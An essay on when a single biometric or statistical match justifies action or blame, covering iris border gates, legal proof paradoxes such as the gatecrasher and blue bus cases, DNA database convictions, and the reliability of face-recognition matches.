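Border gates for registered travellers are the best case for acting on a single match. Suppose a gate identifies people by both eyes and has the same error rates as the iris program in NIST's test at its stricter setting. It then misses 0.61% of registered travellers and wrongly matches 0.1% of unregistered people. Suppose also that one in a thousand people at the gate isn't registered. Out of a million people, the gate would admit about 993,000 registered travellers and one unregistered person, and send the other 7,000 or so to an officer.

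An officer who spent one minute rechecking each person the gate admitted would need about 16,500 hours, or eight working years, to find the one who shouldn't have passed. The officer might still miss him, since passport officers also make mistakes with faces. The officer would be more useful helping the 7,000 people the gate refused.

One match is enough here because nearly everyone in the queue is entitled to pass, travellers cooperate with the camera, and a wrongly refused traveller loses only a few minutes. A working gate may do worse than NIST's test, and the error rate covers only people who match by chance, not impostors who have prepared for the gate. But a second scan wouldn't stop every impostor, because a gate that compares faces with passports would accept a blended photograph again.

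### Can a high probability justify blame?

So far, the right decision has depended only on how likely the match is to be correct and how much harm would come from wrongly acting or wrongly failing to act. Many philosophers and lawyers think that blame and punishment require something more.

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and nobody can tell which. Each spectator has a 50.1% chance of being a gatecrasher, which is enough for a civil case if the standard is "more probable than not". Yet it seems wrong that the organisers could pick any spectator, sue him and win. Even if only ten had paid, which would raise the chance to 99%, most people would still object to convicting a spectator on that figure alone.

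People object much less to relying on a witness than to relying on statistics, even when the witness is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness's testimony but typically won't hold the company liable based on its market share, although the chance of error is the same.

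The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the statistics lack a causal connection to what the defendant did. In her example, a taxi causes an accident at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the fact that it was red would explain his testimony. The causal connection can also run from the evidence to the accident. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain why one of its taxis caused an accident. But Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it.

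Thomson argued that a jury that convicts on a 95% probability alone is merely lucky if its verdict is true. The jury is like the friend of somebody who holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The ticket holder has a 95% chance of losing, but his friend doesn't *know* that he will lose, even if he does. To avoid relying on luck, she argued, a jury needs facts that guarantee the defendant's guilt, as a taxi's colour would if it caused the witness's report. She didn't claim that such causal evidence makes guilt more probable, and she accepted that witnesses may be less reliable than statistics.

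She still compared W and M, which she called the "mistake-loss" and the "omission-loss", but changed what the jury has to be sure of. The more the mistake-loss exceeds the omission-loss, the surer the jury must be that it has such a guarantee. A 99% probability of guilt doesn't help if the jury knows it has no such guarantee.

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind this argument and ask the simpler question of whether the court would have reached the same finding if the defendant had been innocent. If the court relies on a video of John climbing the fence, it probably wouldn't have, because there would be no such video if he hadn't climbed it. If the court relies on the share of gatecrashers, it would convict John even if he had bought a ticket, because his ticket would hardly change the share. They call the first finding *sensitive* to the truth and the second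 insensitive.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. Suppose parents can choose the legal system under which their children will live. One system convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other also uses statistics and convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Their legal argument is about incentives. Suppose John knows that 98% of the crowd are gatecrashing and that the court will convict on that figure. He will be convicted whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no incentive to pay. They leave open whether blaming someone, unlike convicting him, requires knowledge.

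### The probabilists' reply

Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, argue that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. Smith, in *Against Legal Probabilism*, reports that they see the reluctance to convict on statistics as an intuition that may have no principled basis. Courts that free defendants who are 99% likely to be guilty will nearly always be freeing criminals. Courts also convict on eyewitness testimony, which may be wrong more than 1% of the time.

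Refusing to use statistics can be unjust too. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross defends holding people or companies liable on statistics alone in some civil cases, because the injured person may otherwise get nothing. In a Californian case from 1980, several companies had sold the same harmful drug, and a patient with cancer couldn't show whose product she had been exposed to. The court used the companies' market shares to decide who was liable. That seems fairer than letting all of them off, though they risked money rather than prison.

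Smith has a good reply for criminal trials. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that just one of them paid. Each has a 99% chance of being a thief. The evidence against each is identical, so if it is enough to convict one, it is enough to convict all 100, and the court would then knowingly convict an innocent person. Any legal system will sometimes convict innocent people by mistake, but Smith argues that accepting this risk is very different from punishing a group that the court knows includes an innocent person.

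The argument works against a rule that convicts everyone above a fixed probability, but Smith accepts that it doesn't apply to all statistical evidence. It doesn't apply to a face match, for example, because a picture of one thief shows only one person. The candidates' probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so at most one candidate can be above 50%. A court that convicted on 99% matches in 100 separate cases would expect about one mistake, but it wouldn't know in advance that there would be one.

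### Convictions on DNA alone

DNA evidence poses a problem for the view that courts should never convict on statistics alone. When police find a suspect by searching a database, the match and its statistics may be nearly the whole case against him. Some American appeal courts have ruled that such a match can be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a Missouri judge who considered a match sufficient if the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and innocent contact couldn't explain the DNA.

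Both Thomson's test and the sensitivity test can explain why a DNA match differs as evidence from the share of gatecrashers. If the defendant left the stain, that caused the match, and if he hadn't left it, the laboratory would almost certainly not have found his profile in it. Enoch and colleagues add that accepting DNA evidence doesn't weaken the incentive to obey the law, because a person deciding whether to commit a crime can hardly ever know that his DNA will match a stain left by somebody else.

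But a match can pass these tests and still be too weak to act on. *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* discusses John Puckett, who was convicted of a 1972 murder in San Francisco. In 2004 police compared DNA from the scene with 338,000 profiles, and only his matched. A random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. If, for illustration, two million men, including those in the database, could equally well have been the killer, then on average about 1.5 of the untested men would also match. The match alone would then give Puckett about a 40% chance of being the source. Both sides in the dispute over database searches would get this figure. The jury also heard that he had lived in the area at the time and had a later conviction for sexual assault, so the case did not rest on DNA alone.

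### Is a face match purely statistical?

Thomson discusses a case similar to a face match. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man kill somebody, and the defendant, Mullins, fits the description. Only one man in ten million fits it, but in a world of a billion men, 100 would. The killer's appearance caused the witness's report, so the report is individual evidence that a man of this description did it, but not that Mullins did, because the report would be the same if any of the other 99 had been the killer. If the description were so unusual that only Mullins fitted it, the report would be individual evidence against him.

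A face match passes or fails her test in the same way. If the man in the gallery is the thief, his face caused the picture and the picture caused the score. With a sharp picture and a strict threshold, hardly anyone else's face would have produced that score, so the match is evidence against him in particular. The dim still in Robert Williams's case brought up 243 candidates, so it was evidence only that the thief looked roughly like all of them, not that he was Williams in particular.

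Most matches above a strict threshold do well on the sensitivity test. If this man had been innocent, the camera would have filmed someone else, and the software would probably not have returned him. The exceptions are people whose records match almost anything, like the blank and blurred ones that Dai and colleagues found. A search without a threshold also fails the test when the question is whether the thief is in the gallery, because it always returns a candidate. According to *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019), the legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related test called safety, which a finding fails if it could easily have been wrong. A match to someone with several close look-alikes would do badly on that test.

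The difference between individual and statistical evidence matters much less to a probabilist. Ross points out that one can assess even an eyewitness statistically, by asking how often similar witnesses are wrong, and that nobody has clearly defined statistical evidence. A probabilist asks whether the probability is high enough and whether the court can trust it.

A calibrated percentage can hide the difference that Thomson and Enoch and colleagues care about. A probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, may come from even prior odds and a match with a likelihood ratio of 99. It may also come from prior odds of 99 to 1 and a match with a likelihood ratio of 1. In the second case the match adds no evidence, and the case against the suspect rests on the prior odds alone, as it does for the spectator at the rodeo. To tell the two cases apart, a court needs to see the likelihood ratio separately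 from the prior odds. In *Just Probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) tries to reconcile the two sides by keeping a probability threshold but using Thomson's causal analysis to work out the probability, so that statistics alone don't determine it.

*Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* argues that, even on a probabilist view, people are right to hesitate over a single statistic in real cases, because the model behind it may be wrong. Suppose a program gives a match a 99.9% chance of being right, but there is a 5% chance that its calibration doesn't hold for this kind of picture, in which case the match has only a 50% chance of being right. The overall probability is 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 97.4%. That isn't enough for someone who thinks a wrong conviction is 99 times as bad as a wrong acquittal and therefore needs 99% to convict. Running the same program on another frame would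 leave most of the doubt in place, because the calibration could be wrong for both frames. The phone records in the earlier example don't depend on the program, and if they placed the man near the shop, the probability would rise to about 99.8%.
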